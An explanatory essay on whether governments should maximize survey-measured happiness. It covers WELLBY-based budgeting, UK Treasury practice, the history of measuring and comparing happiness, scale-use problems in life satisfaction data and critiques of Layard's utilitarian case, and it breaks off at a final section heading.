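# Should governments maximize measured happiness? The arguments for and against

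## What it would mean for a government to maximize wellbeing

Governments usually judge their policies by objective measures such as income, employment, health and exam results. Since the 1990s, a growing number of economists have argued that governments should also ask people how their lives are going. Some, including Richard Layard of the London School of Economics, go further and want governments to choose policies by how much those policies raise people's own ratings of their lives. Jeremy Bentham was already recommending the greatest happiness of the greatest number in 1776. The modern version adds a numerical measure of happiness and a procedure for allocating public money by it.

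### What the surveys ask

Subjective wellbeing is how people feel and how they judge their own lives, as they report it. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues guidelines on measuring it, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, or of some part of it. Affect is pleasant or unpleasant feeling at or near the moment of asking. Eudaimonia covers the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful. "Wellbeing" without the adjective is much broader. The OECD's framework for it includes income, safety and the state of the environment, so a government can pursue wellbeing in that sense without asking people how they feel or how they judge their lives.

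Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) added four questions about wellbeing to a large household survey in April 2011. The life satisfaction question asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Two other questions measure affect by asking how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday, and the fourth asks whether the things they do in their lives are worthwhile. The ONS advises against combining the four answers, so anyone who wants to maximize a single number has to pick one.

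*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019), which Layard co-wrote, is the fullest practical statement of the proposal. It chooses life satisfaction as the measure because the question is cheap to ask and easy to explain, politicians are comfortable with it, and it lets people judge their own lives. The four economists admit that people can lie, that questionnaire design can influence the answers, and that whole numbers make a coarse scale, but they defend life satisfaction as the best measure for now. The precedent they follow is the quality-adjusted life year, the unit health economists use to combine length and quality of life. British officials adopted it in a rough state and improved it as they used it.

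The choice of happiness measure could change a government's policies. Frijters and colleagues mention that when researchers add up people's moods over the previous day, unemployment does not make people unhappy, and they treat this as a mark against the method. On the life satisfaction question, losing a job lowers a British worker's score by 0.46 points. A government that maximized daily mood would presumably spend much less on getting people into work than one that maximized life satisfaction, though both could claim to be maximizing happiness.

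To compare policies, economists convert the answers into WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Ten people who each gain half a point for two years gain 10 WELLBYs in total, the same as one person who gains 5 points for two years.

### Publishing, consulting, maximizing

People who favour "wellbeing policy" may mean any of three proposals. The mildest is that statistical agencies should collect and publish figures on wellbeing, which would not commit a government to acting on them. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that official surveys include questions about wellbeing. By 2023, according to the OECD, close to 90 per cent of its mostly rich member countries asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys.

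A stronger proposal is that officials should use the figures as one input to decisions. Graham and MacLennan (2020) defend this position in *Policy insights from the new science of well-being*. They want survey data to complement the standard measures, which they show have missed large changes, such as the sharp fall in life satisfaction in China during the record growth of the 1990s. They also caution against judging a policy's effects by any single measure of wellbeing.

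The strongest proposal makes the sum of everyone's wellbeing the government's only goal, with income, health and the rest counting only as means to it. Frijters and colleagues defend this proposal, which is the main target of the objections, but they do not hold to it throughout. Their nearer aim, when they discuss next steps, is to include wellbeing in a dashboard of indicators, which is the input proposal again. A reader can accept that without accepting the article's subtitle, "Wellbeing as the Goal of Government".

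Compulsory schooling shows how much the proposals differ. Frijters and colleagues list a fall of 0.03 points in life satisfaction from an extra year of it. The estimate rests on a 1972 change in British schooling rules, and they express high confidence in it for the UK. A minister who only publishes wellbeing figures can note the finding without acting on it. If she treats wellbeing as one input, she weighs the loss against the skills and earnings that the extra year brings. If her only goal is to maximize total life satisfaction, skills and earnings count only to the extent that they raise somebody's life satisfaction, and she ought to let the pupils leave unless the extra year raises other people's scores enough to make up the loss.

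The journal *Behavioural Public Policy* published the final version of the article in 2020 with a set of replies. Akerlof, Oliver and Sunstein (2020) reported in *Editorial Introduction* that they disagreed among themselves about whether happiness research should inform policy at all. They arranged the replies from least to most critical.

### The wellbeing-per-pound rule

How would a government go about maximizing the sum? Frijters and colleagues begin with a fixed budget. Elected politicians decide how much the state spends, and the rule only divides it up. For each possible policy, officials estimate the extra happiness it would produce and its net cost, which includes any later savings or expenses elsewhere in the public finances (lower benefit payments, for instance). They rank the policies by happiness gained per pound and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The last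 policy to qualify sets the critical ratio, written λ, and every other policy must beat it:

extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ

With the critical ratio, λ, officials don't have to compare every policy with every other. Once they have roughly estimated λ by trial and error, a department can test its own project against it without knowing what the other departments are planning.

Traditional cost-benefit analysis measures both benefits and costs in pounds, so in principle it also determines how large public spending should be, since the government would fund everything worth more than it costs. Frijters and colleagues think this is politically unrealistic. They also object to pounds as the unit of benefit because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Sorting the results by income group only partly fixes this, because income and happiness are only loosely related. Measuring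 benefits in happiness avoids the problem but requires a large assumption, which they state openly: the scale must be cardinal, like temperature, so that equal steps are equal amounts, and one person's level must be comparable with another's.

Suppose a government has £6 million to spend and can choose one of three programmes that each cost £6 million. The example is invented, but the 0.46 for the job scheme matches the British unemployment effect above.

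| Programme | People | Starting score | Gain in points | Years | WELLBYs | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | 200,000 | 7.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 10,000 | £600 |
| Therapy | 8,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8,000 | £750 |
| Job scheme | 5,000 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 3 | 6,900 | about £870 |

Under the rule, the government funds the parks, and the critical ratio is one WELLBY per £600. With a budget of £12 million, the government would also fund therapy, and the critical ratio would fall to one WELLBY per £750. It would need another £6 million to fund the job scheme too.

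Many people will find this result odd. The park users were already doing well, and an average gain of 0.05 could mean that one in twenty of them answers 8 instead of 7 while the rest answer as before. The therapy patients started at 4 and gained ten times as much, for twice as long. Frijters and colleagues add up the gains without using the starting scores, though they allow that one can argue for giving extra weight to the miserable.

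The ranking is also sensitive to small errors. The parks beat therapy only if the average gain is above 0.04. If the true figure is 0.03, the parks yield 6,000 WELLBYs and drop to last place. Where £6 million goes therefore depends on one or two hundredths of a point, and estimates of small effects are not that precise. Frijters and colleagues list a gain of 0.0066 points in Germany and about 0.0031 in the UK for an extra hectare of green space within a kilometre of the home. They concede that many applications will need finer measures than life satisfaction. The problem is worst for policies that help a great many people slightly, because any error in the estimated gain per person is multiplied by the number of people.

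Taxes and regulations need a different treatment because there is no fixed sum to divide. For a tax change that pays for itself, Frijters and colleagues estimate how it alters each person's happiness and add up the changes. They treat a new regulation the same way, but it may also cost or save the government money, which they convert into WELLBYs using the critical ratio. At one WELLBY per £600, a regulation that costs the government £600,000 uses money that could have bought 1,000 WELLBYs elsewhere, so its other effects must add up to more than 1,000 WELLBYs for it to be worthwhile.

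Some of the remaining choices are not technical, including how much to discount later gains, such as those in the third year of the job scheme. Frijters and colleagues suggest that a pure time discount may often be enough (1.5 per cent a year in the Treasury guidance they cite), without a further discount for future people being richer, since the benefits are already in units of happiness.

Saving a life is harder to value, because officials need to know which score is no better than not living at all. Frijters and colleagues write that one could "at a stretch" take it to be 0, but they also cite a study of British respondents that put it at around 2. A year lived at 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs on the first view and 5 on the second. Using the lower figure for a year of life would move money away from keeping people alive and towards making the living more satisfied. If only total WELLBYs matter,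 a policy that triples the number of births while halving the WELLBYs of each person born is also an improvement. Frijters and colleagues guess that most people would settle somewhere between that view and complete indifference to the number of people.

They expect a government that followed the rule to spend more on mental health and on relationships. Among British adults, their chosen factors explain only 19 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounts for 46 per cent of that explained variation, and income for 10 per cent. This breakdown doesn't show what it would cost to change anything, and for that officials need causal estimates. Frijters and colleagues propose an official public list of these estimates, which anyone with a better study could challenge. Their first draft gives a rise of 0.71 points for recovery from depression to full mental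 health, and 0.14 for a doubling of household income in the UK. They accept that such a list would greatly influence budgets, but they leave largely open who should run the reviews of it, which would be a powerful job under a government with only one goal.

### Where governments stand in 2026

The UK has gone further than most countries in writing wellbeing into its official methods, but it uses measured wellbeing as an input to decisions, not as the single goal. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, defines the social value of a proposal as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. It uses "wellbeing" loosely here, since the same passage counts prosperity, justice, security and the climate under social value. Survey answers are one of several ways to value things that have no market price.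 Analysts estimate a policy's effect on life satisfaction, which they can then convert into pounds at a standard price per WELLBY and include with the other benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The Treasury also rejects the step on which the wellbeing-per-pound rule depends, which is using summary measures of social value to compare proposals with different objectives. It tells officials to use these measures only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) had already denied that the Treasury allocates funds by simply ranking unlike projects by their ratio of benefits to costs. A department may therefore use WELLBYs to choose between two designs for a therapy service, but not to show that parks should have the money instead. Ministers make that decision, and they may weigh whatever they think relevant.

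HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives more detailed instructions. It explains how officials can use wellbeing evidence alongside existing methods at each stage of a policy, from the first research to the final evaluation. On 23 June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing. She promised a meeting with a minister but did not promise an update. Even the questioner, a committed supporter who belongs to a parliamentary group on wellbeing economics, was asking for wellbeing to be one input into policy decisions, having praised the field as a means of "supplementing" conventional economics.

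The supply of wellbeing data has become less secure. The ONS paused its annual wellbeing estimates, starting with the year from April 2023, because the survey behind them had problems with response rates and weighting. It called the pause temporary and kept publishing more frequent figures from a smaller survey. The pause is a nuisance for a government that uses wellbeing data among many other considerations, but a government whose only goal was to maximize total wellbeing would have lost its main way of measuring it.

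The pattern is similar elsewhere. Of 27 national wellbeing initiatives in OECD countries as of 2023, 20 included subjective measures. The uses the OECD describes are monitoring trends, giving early warning of other problems, and helping to design and evaluate policies, sometimes as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis. All of these fit the two milder proposals. Bhutan, well known for its official pursuit of happiness, is not a clear exception. Frijters and colleagues class its happiness index with those that combine a set of characteristics thought desirable, rather than adding up people's ratings of their own lives. There is no clear example of a state that has made the sum of those ratings its sole goal, though it is hard to prove that none has.

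## Whether happiness can be measured and added up, from Bentham to modern surveys

The wellbeing-per-pound rule depends on measuring happiness and comparing it between people. Economists have argued about both for more than two hundred years and have found the comparison harder.

### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's machine

Jeremy Bentham set out a method for measuring and adding up pleasures and pains in 1789, in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. For one person, the value of a single pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come). Because acts also have later effects, Bentham adds fecundity (the chance that a pleasure brings more pleasures, or a pain more pains) and purity (the chance that a feeling does not bring its opposite). He notes that these two are strictly properties of the act,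 not of the feeling. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people who feel the effects.

In Bentham's procedure, a legislator starts with one person whom an act directly affects and values the pleasures and pains it first produces, then those that follow from them. Subtracting the pains from the pleasures gives the act's tendency for that person. The legislator repeats this for everyone else affected, then subtracts the total losses from the total gains. If the result is positive, the act is good for the community.

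A council deciding whether a fair may play music until midnight could follow Bentham and add up the pleasures and pains. Bentham gives no units and doesn't say how to combine intensity with duration, so the numbers here are invented and multiplying the two is a guess at what he meant. If a visitor enjoys four hours at 3 units an hour and then has a headache for two hours at 2 units an hour, the balance is 8. A neighbour who lies awake for six hours at 2 units an hour loses 12. With 100 visitors and 50 neighbours, the total is 800 − 600 = 200, so the council should allow the music. But if each sleepless hour counts as 3 units, the neighbours lose 900 between them and the council should refuse. The decision depends on whether 2 is the right number for a neighbour's sleepless hour on the same scale that gives a visitor's hour of enjoyment a 3.

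Bentham had no way to measure how intense a pleasure was. He remarked that when people value an estate, they consider how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon, but never the intensity of the pleasures it will give, because that depends on what each owner makes of it. He thought legislators should keep the full calculation in view and come as close to it as they could, though he did not expect anyone to carry it out before every decision. In a manuscript, he conceded that adding up different people's happiness might look "fictitious" when considered rigorously, but he thought political reasoning would come to a stop without it.

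Francis Edgeworth, an economist with more faith in mathematics, tried to supply the missing measurement in 1881. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagines a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that records the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Its needle traces a curve, and the person's happiness between two dates is the area between the curve and the zero line. If h(t) is the height at time t, then

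happiness from a to b = ∫ h(t) dt, taken from a to b

and the happiness of a society is the sum of these areas. This is Bentham's intensity times duration, but for feelings that change all the time.

Edgeworth had no hedonimeter, so he still needed a unit, and he took one from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations grow with their physical causes. A person holding a weight notices an addition to it only above a certain threshold. Edgeworth made the just perceivable increment of pleasure his unit and counted all such increments as equal, whoever felt them. In principle that settles the dispute over the fair, since the council could count the noticeable steps between the neighbour's sleepless night and a quiet one.

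It also gives someone who can distinguish twenty levels of comfort between hunger and a full stomach twice the weight of someone who can distinguish ten, although nothing shows that she feels twice as much. Edgeworth accepted unequal weights. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he drew on evolutionary biology as well as psychophysics, and his mathematical model of each individual included a capacity for pleasure. He used the idea of unequal capacity to defend privileges of birth, talent and sex. Other pioneers of mathematical economics were less confident that anyone could measure pleasure. *Economic essays* quotes Stanley Jevons, who helped to invent the theory of marginal utility, as doubting that people could often call one pleasure an exact multiple of another.

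### Why economists gave up comparing people

In 1932 Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics argued that comparisons of different people's happiness had no place in economics as a science. We can learn from Anna's choices that she prefers a holiday to a new sofa, and we can examine our own minds. But neither method lets us determine whether Anna enjoys her holiday more than Ben enjoys his, and Robbins saw no other method. He later repeated a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's principles to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that they could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption that economists should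 not present as a finding.

Economists could agree with him because they no longer needed quantities of pleasure to explain markets. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen showed how to derive a consumer's demand from the order of her preferences alone. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The numbers are purely ordinal, so adding hers to anyone else's would be meaningless. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to increase wellbeing, "utility" came to refer to preferences instead of happiness, and economists mostly stopped measuring or comparing feelings.

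This left them with very little to say about policy. Without comparing one person's happiness with another's, an economist can call a change an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Allowing music at the fair fails that test, and so does banning it, because either choice leaves somebody worse off than the other would.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how deep the difficulty goes. Anna ranks parks above therapy above a job scheme. Ben ranks therapy above the job scheme above parks, and Chloe ranks the job scheme above parks above therapy. A majority prefers parks to therapy, a majority prefers therapy to the job scheme, and a majority prefers the job scheme to parks, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn everyone's rankings into one consistent social ranking while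 meeting four conditions that look mild:

- the rule works for any set of individual rankings;
- if everybody prefers x to y, society does too;
- society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y;
- no one person's preferences always prevail.

Robbins had argued that comparisons between people are unscientific. Arrow's theorem shows that a government which refuses to make them, and uses only people's rankings, cannot have a satisfactory rule for ranking policies. Anna might be only slightly annoyed to lose the parks while Ben would be desperate without therapy. That would be a good reason to choose therapy, but their rankings don't show how strongly they feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's feelings doesn't help unless their scales are comparable. A government that only adds up gains needs to know only that one unit for Anna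 equals one unit for Ben. A government that wants to favour the worse off must also know which of them is worse off to begin with.

### The return of measurement

Arrow's theorem gives a reason to compare people's utility but doesn't provide a way to do it. That required asking people how they felt, which economists began to do again in the 1970s. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave this work a theory, which he traced to Bentham. He separated decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Ordinalists had assumed that economists could learn about utility only from choices. But if people misjudge or misremember what makes them feel good, their choices are a poor guide to experienced utility, and it has to be measured separately.

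The best evidence that people misremember how they felt comes from a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, in which 154 patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. These reports give a crude version of Edgeworth's curve. Afterwards the patients judged the total amount of pain. Their judgements reflected the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made hardly any difference, although a longer procedure at the same level of pain involves more total pain, measured as the area under the curve.

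Minute-by-minute reports are impractical for whole populations. In 2004 Kahneman, Alan Krueger and three colleagues proposed day reconstruction instead, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. In the first large trial, which involved 909 working women in Texas, intimate relations were the most pleasant episodes and the morning commute was the least pleasant. Researchers can weight each episode's rating by its length to get something close to the area that Edgeworth wanted.

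People answer the life satisfaction question by judging their lives, not by adding up their feelings from moment to moment, so a WELLBY resembles Edgeworth's unit only in form. Whether this is a defect depends on whether feelings or judgements matter more. Either way, evidence for one measure doesn't automatically support the other.

One way to check whether answers to such questions reflect anything outside the questionnaire is to ask people who know the respondent. In 2009, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples with nearly 9,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and the ratings that friends or relatives gave them. That is far from perfect agreement, but random guessing would give a correlation of 0. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction than for feelings.

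Researchers can also check survey answers against what people do later. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald did this in 2022, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over time. The lower people scored their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later. A single number for feelings predicted leaving better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. The chance of leaving also rose by roughly equal amounts for each point down the scale.

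The evidence from deaths is more ambiguous. Heli Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues followed 22,461 healthy Finnish adults for twenty years after a questionnaire in 1975. Dissatisfied men were about twice as likely to die in that time as satisfied men of the same age, and still about one and a half times as likely after the researchers allowed for marital status, class, smoking, drinking and exercise. Women showed no similar pattern. In a later study of about 720,000 British women, unhappiness did not predict death once the researchers adjusted for health and circumstances. This weakens the case that making people happier would help them live longer. It is less damaging to the case that happiness can be measured, since answers that fall with bad health still contain information, though that information might be mostly about health.

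None of this directly answers Robbins's objection. A score can predict divorce very well even if one person's 6 means the same level of happiness as another's 8. And even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, the step from 3 to 4 may be a larger or smaller change in happiness than the step from 7 to 8.

### How relabelling can reverse a ranking

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang formalized this last worry as a theorem. Suppose two people in one group both answer 5, while two people in another answer 2 and 7. The means are 5 and 4.5, so the first group is happier on average. Squaring every answer keeps the answers in the same order but changes the means to 25 and 26.5, so the second group now has the higher mean. If the scale is only ordinal, the data give no reason to prefer the original numbers to their squares.

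Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that real data almost never allow two groups to be ranked by mean happiness without an assumption about the scale. One group would need a larger share of its members above every cut-off (above 2, above 3 and so on), with a further allowance for differences that broad answers hide. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that two people who both answer "pretty happy" in a three-answer survey may feel quite different.

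Researchers often deal with this by assuming that true happiness follows a bell-shaped normal distribution in each group. That isn't enough either. Suppose group A has the higher mean μ and group B the larger variance σ². Relabel happiness h as exp(ch), where c is a positive number. This keeps the order of all the levels but stretches the top of the scale, and the new mean of each group is exp(cμ + ½c²σ²). Group B overtakes group A as soon as

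c > 2(μ of A − μ of B) ÷ (σ² of B − σ² of A)

If A has the larger variance, a relabelling that stretches the bottom of the scale also reverses the ranking. The ranking holds under every relabelling only if the variances are exactly equal.

In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to well-known findings. Nigeria ranks fifth out of 59 countries if happiness is normally distributed, first if the top of the scale is stretched until happiness is about as unequal as American wealth, and last if the bottom is stretched to the same degree. They also re-examined the claim that a percentage point of unemployment does 1.7 times as much harm as a point of inflation. The ratio falls to 1 if the top is stretched mildly. If the top is stretched until happiness is roughly as skewed as American incomes, unemployment appears to do no harm. If the bottom is stretched instead, unemployment appears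 to do about twice as much harm as inflation.

Bond and Lang's reason for this is that stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect as caring more about the least happy, who are the people unemployment hits. A seemingly technical choice about coding may therefore also be a choice about whose happiness counts. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Lang prefers to judge countries by indicators that do not depend on a happiness scale, such as suicide, illness, lifespan and environmental damage.

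### The replies

Everyone in this dispute accepts the mathematics. What the replies contest is whether the relabellings that do the damage are believable.

Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed in 2023 that reversals arise because a group's mean depends on both the share of its members above each cut-off and the width of the step at that cut-off. In the example of 5 and 5 against 2 and 7, the first group is ahead on the three steps between 2 and 5, because both of its members have climbed them and only one member of the other group has. It is behind on the two steps between 5 and 7. The ranking reverses only if the top two steps are together wider than the lower three. Squaring the scores narrowly achieves this, making the top two steps 24 units wide and the lower three 21. If one group is ahead on every step, no stretching of the scale can reverse the result. This reply assumes that everyone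 uses the same scale. If a finding fails the every-step test, the reply rescues it only for readers who think the necessary stretch unlikely.

Michael Plant, the philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, thinks survey respondents treat the steps on a happiness scale as equal. He argues that they want the researcher to understand them, but nobody has told them what a 7 means. They therefore look for the reading that everyone else would find natural, much as two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. His argument assumes that respondents think about the question cooperatively and all settle on the same ends for the scale as well as the same spacing. Older experiments lend some support to the equal spacing. When Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people which ages go with five labels from "young" to "old", the respondents divided a lifetime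 into roughly equal intervals of 15 years.

The most thorough test of whether the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026). They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States a life satisfaction question, then showed them a line with a slider for each answer from 0 to 10. Respondents moved the sliders until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. On an index from 0 (equal gaps) to 1 (all the distance in a single gap), the average was 0.17. About a third of respondents wanted perfectly equal gaps, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, gave mostly lower scores. The slider method assumes that people can report how they used a scale, and the height comparison assumes that they rate their lives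 the way they rate their height.

They then reran 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers and looked for relabellings that would change the findings. If any order-preserving relabelling is allowed, about 60 per cent of the 28,522 estimates can change sign. If relabellings can depart from equal steps only as far as people do when they use the scale, the share drops to 25 per cent, and it is close to zero among the main results that were originally statistically significant. Marriage, income and employment do not switch from good to bad because of how people space their answers. Scales for trust and attitudes to risk, which economists use with little controversy, were more fragile than wellbeing scales.

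To rank policies, however, a government has to know how much bigger one effect is than another, not just the sign of each, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's results are much less reassuring about relative size. Under the same modest relabellings, the effect of unemployment relative to that of the logarithm of income varies from about 2 to about 5. In a sample of 1.2 million Americans, the usual calculation implies that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With mildly unequal steps, the figure can be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

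This could reverse the result of the invented comparison in which parks produced 10,000 WELLBYs and therapy 8,000. Therapy would produce more if a point near its patients' starting score of 4 were more than 1.25 times as wide as a point near the park users' 7.5. Although an average score of 0.17 seems small, it means that a typical step on a scale from 0 to 10 differs from the average width by roughly half. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no common pattern in who stretches which part of the scale, so some of this unevenness should cancel out across thousands of respondents, but nobody has shown that enough of it does to settle a comparison this close.

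Medians would avoid the difficulty, because the middle person stays in the middle however the steps between scores are stretched. But they are of little use to the wellbeing-per-pound rule, because they don't add up to a total and usually don't change if one park user in twenty answers 8 instead of 7.

### When people mean different things by a 7

Unequal steps are a problem even if everyone uses the same scale. Robbins worried that they don't, and Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis of a common scale wherever their data let them test it (still assuming a bell-shaped distribution or a stretched version of one). Barrington-Leigh (2024) describes one source of difference, which is that some people simplify the scale to a few prominent answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education predicts who does this, so researchers have underestimated how much income and schooling raise satisfaction.

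One possible remedy is to have everyone rate the same thing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for every respondent. If Anna and Ben look at the same shade of grey and she rates its darkness 8 while he says 6, they are using the numbers differently. From several such answers, the researchers estimate how far each person's scale is shifted up or down and how far it is stretched, and then correct the wellbeing scores. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found large differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics, so the differences would not simply cancel out when comparing groups. The method is the closest thing so far to an answer to the Brahmin, but it assumes that people use numbers the same way when rating greyness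 as when rating their lives. Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for a public evaluation by The Unjournal, praised the method but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. As of that evaluation, in November 2025, a revised version of the paper was still to come.

A person can also change how she uses the scale over time. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) distinguishes this from adaptation, in which the feeling itself returns towards its old level. Someone whose life has improved may still answer 7 because she feels no better, or because she feels better but now sets a higher standard for a 7.

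Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for stricter marking with the help of memory. Their model is

reported score = (true satisfaction − k) ÷ d

where k shifts the scale and d stretches it. If k rises from 0 to 2, a person whose true satisfaction is 8 reports 6. Now ask her today how satisfied she was five years ago. If she remembers correctly, she will rate her old life on today's scale, and the gap between that rating and the one she gave at the time reveals how the scale has moved.

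Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, a rise of 0.23. But in 1964 they remembered their 1959 lives as only a 5.92, which implies a gain of 0.89. Some of the difference comes from bad memory. When Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans how satisfied they had been two weeks before, the remembered scores were 0.12 too low. They assume the error is the same over longer periods, subtract it from each remembered gain, and combine the corrected gains up to 2008. Reported satisfaction shows no clear trend within any of the three survey series for those years (a puzzle economists call the Easterlin paradox). Corrected satisfaction roughly doubles if the scale only shifts. If the scale only stretches, corrected satisfaction rises to about two and a half times its 1959 level, or 17.2 on the 1959 scale.

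The correction can also lower the estimated change in satisfaction. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, which is hard to believe of a country under invasion. The corrected figures show a large fall. When asked directly, most respondents also said that what they mean by 0 and 10 has changed to some degree.

Even so, the doubling of American satisfaction depends on how people's memories are interpreted. Richard Easterlin had already suggested that when people rate their past, they remember how little they earned, judge it by today's standards, and wrongly conclude that they were less satisfied then. Prati and Senik accept that this explanation and theirs both fit the data, and they do not estimate how much each explains. Their test of the constant memory error used 557 people's recollections of income over one and two years, which is weak evidence for a chain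 of corrections that covers half a century.

Changes in how people use the scale distort a policy trial less than a national trend, because people with and without the policy live through the same changes in what counts as a good life. But a trial can still mislead if the policy changes the scale only for the people it reaches. A patient who recovers from depression may discover that life can be much better than she had imagined, and then rate as a 7 a state she would once have called a 9. The trial would then understate how much the therapy helped her. Evaluators could check for this by asking patients at the end to rate their lives before treatment, though they would have to trust the patients' memories.

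## The utilitarian case for happiness as the overarching goal

Even if surveys measured happiness perfectly, a government would still need a reason to maximize it. Layard has given much the same reason in his 2005 book *Happiness*, in lectures, and in a later textbook with the economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve. It is a utilitarian one, meaning that the right policy is whichever produces the most happiness, summed over everyone it affects. Layard (2009), in *Should governments promote happiness?*, gives the plainest version. With some help from his other writings, the argument runs as follows:

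1. Feeling good is the only thing that is good without a further reason. Freedom, achievement and self-sacrifice are good because of how they make people feel.
2. Governments have to choose between very different kinds of benefit, so they need one common measure.
3. Each person's happiness counts equally.
4. Income, the usual substitute for happiness, is a poor one.

Therefore governments should aim for as much happiness, and as little misery, as possible.

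### Asking why until the answers stop

Layard argues that happiness is the overarching good by imagining a conversation. If you ask people why self-sacrifice is good, they say it makes others happier. If you ask why freedom is good, they may say it makes people feel better. But if you ask why it matters whether people feel good, they can't give a reason. Layard concludes that other goods derive their goodness from happiness.

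This shows at most that some chains of reasons end in happiness. His conclusion requires that all of them do. Suppose Anna wants to know whether her husband is faithful. Asked why, she says she wants a real marriage and not an imitation of one, and she can't say why that matters either. Layard could reply that an affair would make her miserable if she found out. But Anna wants to know even though knowing may make her miserable, so it is hard to believe that she is only after good feelings. (Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which gives its users any experience they like, raises the same difficulty.)

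Layard says people run out of reasons because the desire to feel good lies so deep in human nature. That may explain why they stop, but it doesn't show that they are right to. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, he also describes the drive for status as hard-wired, citing studies of monkeys, yet he wants to educate people away from envy. He can say that envy makes people unhappy and good feelings do not, but this assumes that happiness is the test, which is what he set out to prove.

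He defends freedom by citing surveys from the early 1990s in which, he says, the twenty least happy countries had all belonged to the Communist bloc. This is a good reason to value freedom, but it can't be the only one. If it were, people who reported high satisfaction under a dictator would have no reason to want elections.

Layard's argument also does not quite match the policy he recommends. His 2005 book defines happiness as feeling good, but the wellbeing-per-pound rule adds up life satisfaction, which is a judgement. If only feelings ultimately matter, a government should presumably measure feelings, and it would then have to take seriously the finding that unemployment has little effect on people's daily mood. Frijters and colleagues, Layard among them, describe their position as mainly utilitarian but with strong elements of contractarianism, the view that a government's authority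 depends on its citizens' agreement. They want to maximize each person's own assessment of her life because they think citizens should have the final word on how their lives are going. That reason is attractive, but it differs from the claim that only feelings matter, because Anna may judge her life a good one for having brought up three children, whether or not she enjoyed it.

The philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt objects that the value of happiness is conditional. On a view of this kind, happiness is worth having only if some other condition is met, such as its having an acceptable source. Suppose someone secretly films a man being humiliated, a thousand people enjoy the film, and the man never learns of it. If happiness is good without conditions, the film has made the world better, and a larger audience would make it better still. A utilitarian can reply that a society that tolerates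 such films will probably be less happy in the long run. This may be true, but few people would give it as their reason for objecting to the film.

If the value of happiness depends on why a person is happy, officials can't tell how much a score of 7 should count, because the score doesn't show the reason. If they chose not to count happiness that comes from cruelty, they would be applying a standard not derived from happiness, and happiness would no longer be the overarching good.

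Wanting your own happiness, even if you want nothing else, does not by itself give you a reason to want everyone's. Layard observes that people who pursue only their own happiness usually fail to get it. This gives Anna a selfish reason to be kind to those around her, but not to maximize the happiness of strangers. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism takes a principle that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society. Anna may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist for a year without toothache, since she gets both the pain and the relief. But the neighbours who lie awake during the fair get none of the visitors' enjoyment.

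### What people say they would choose

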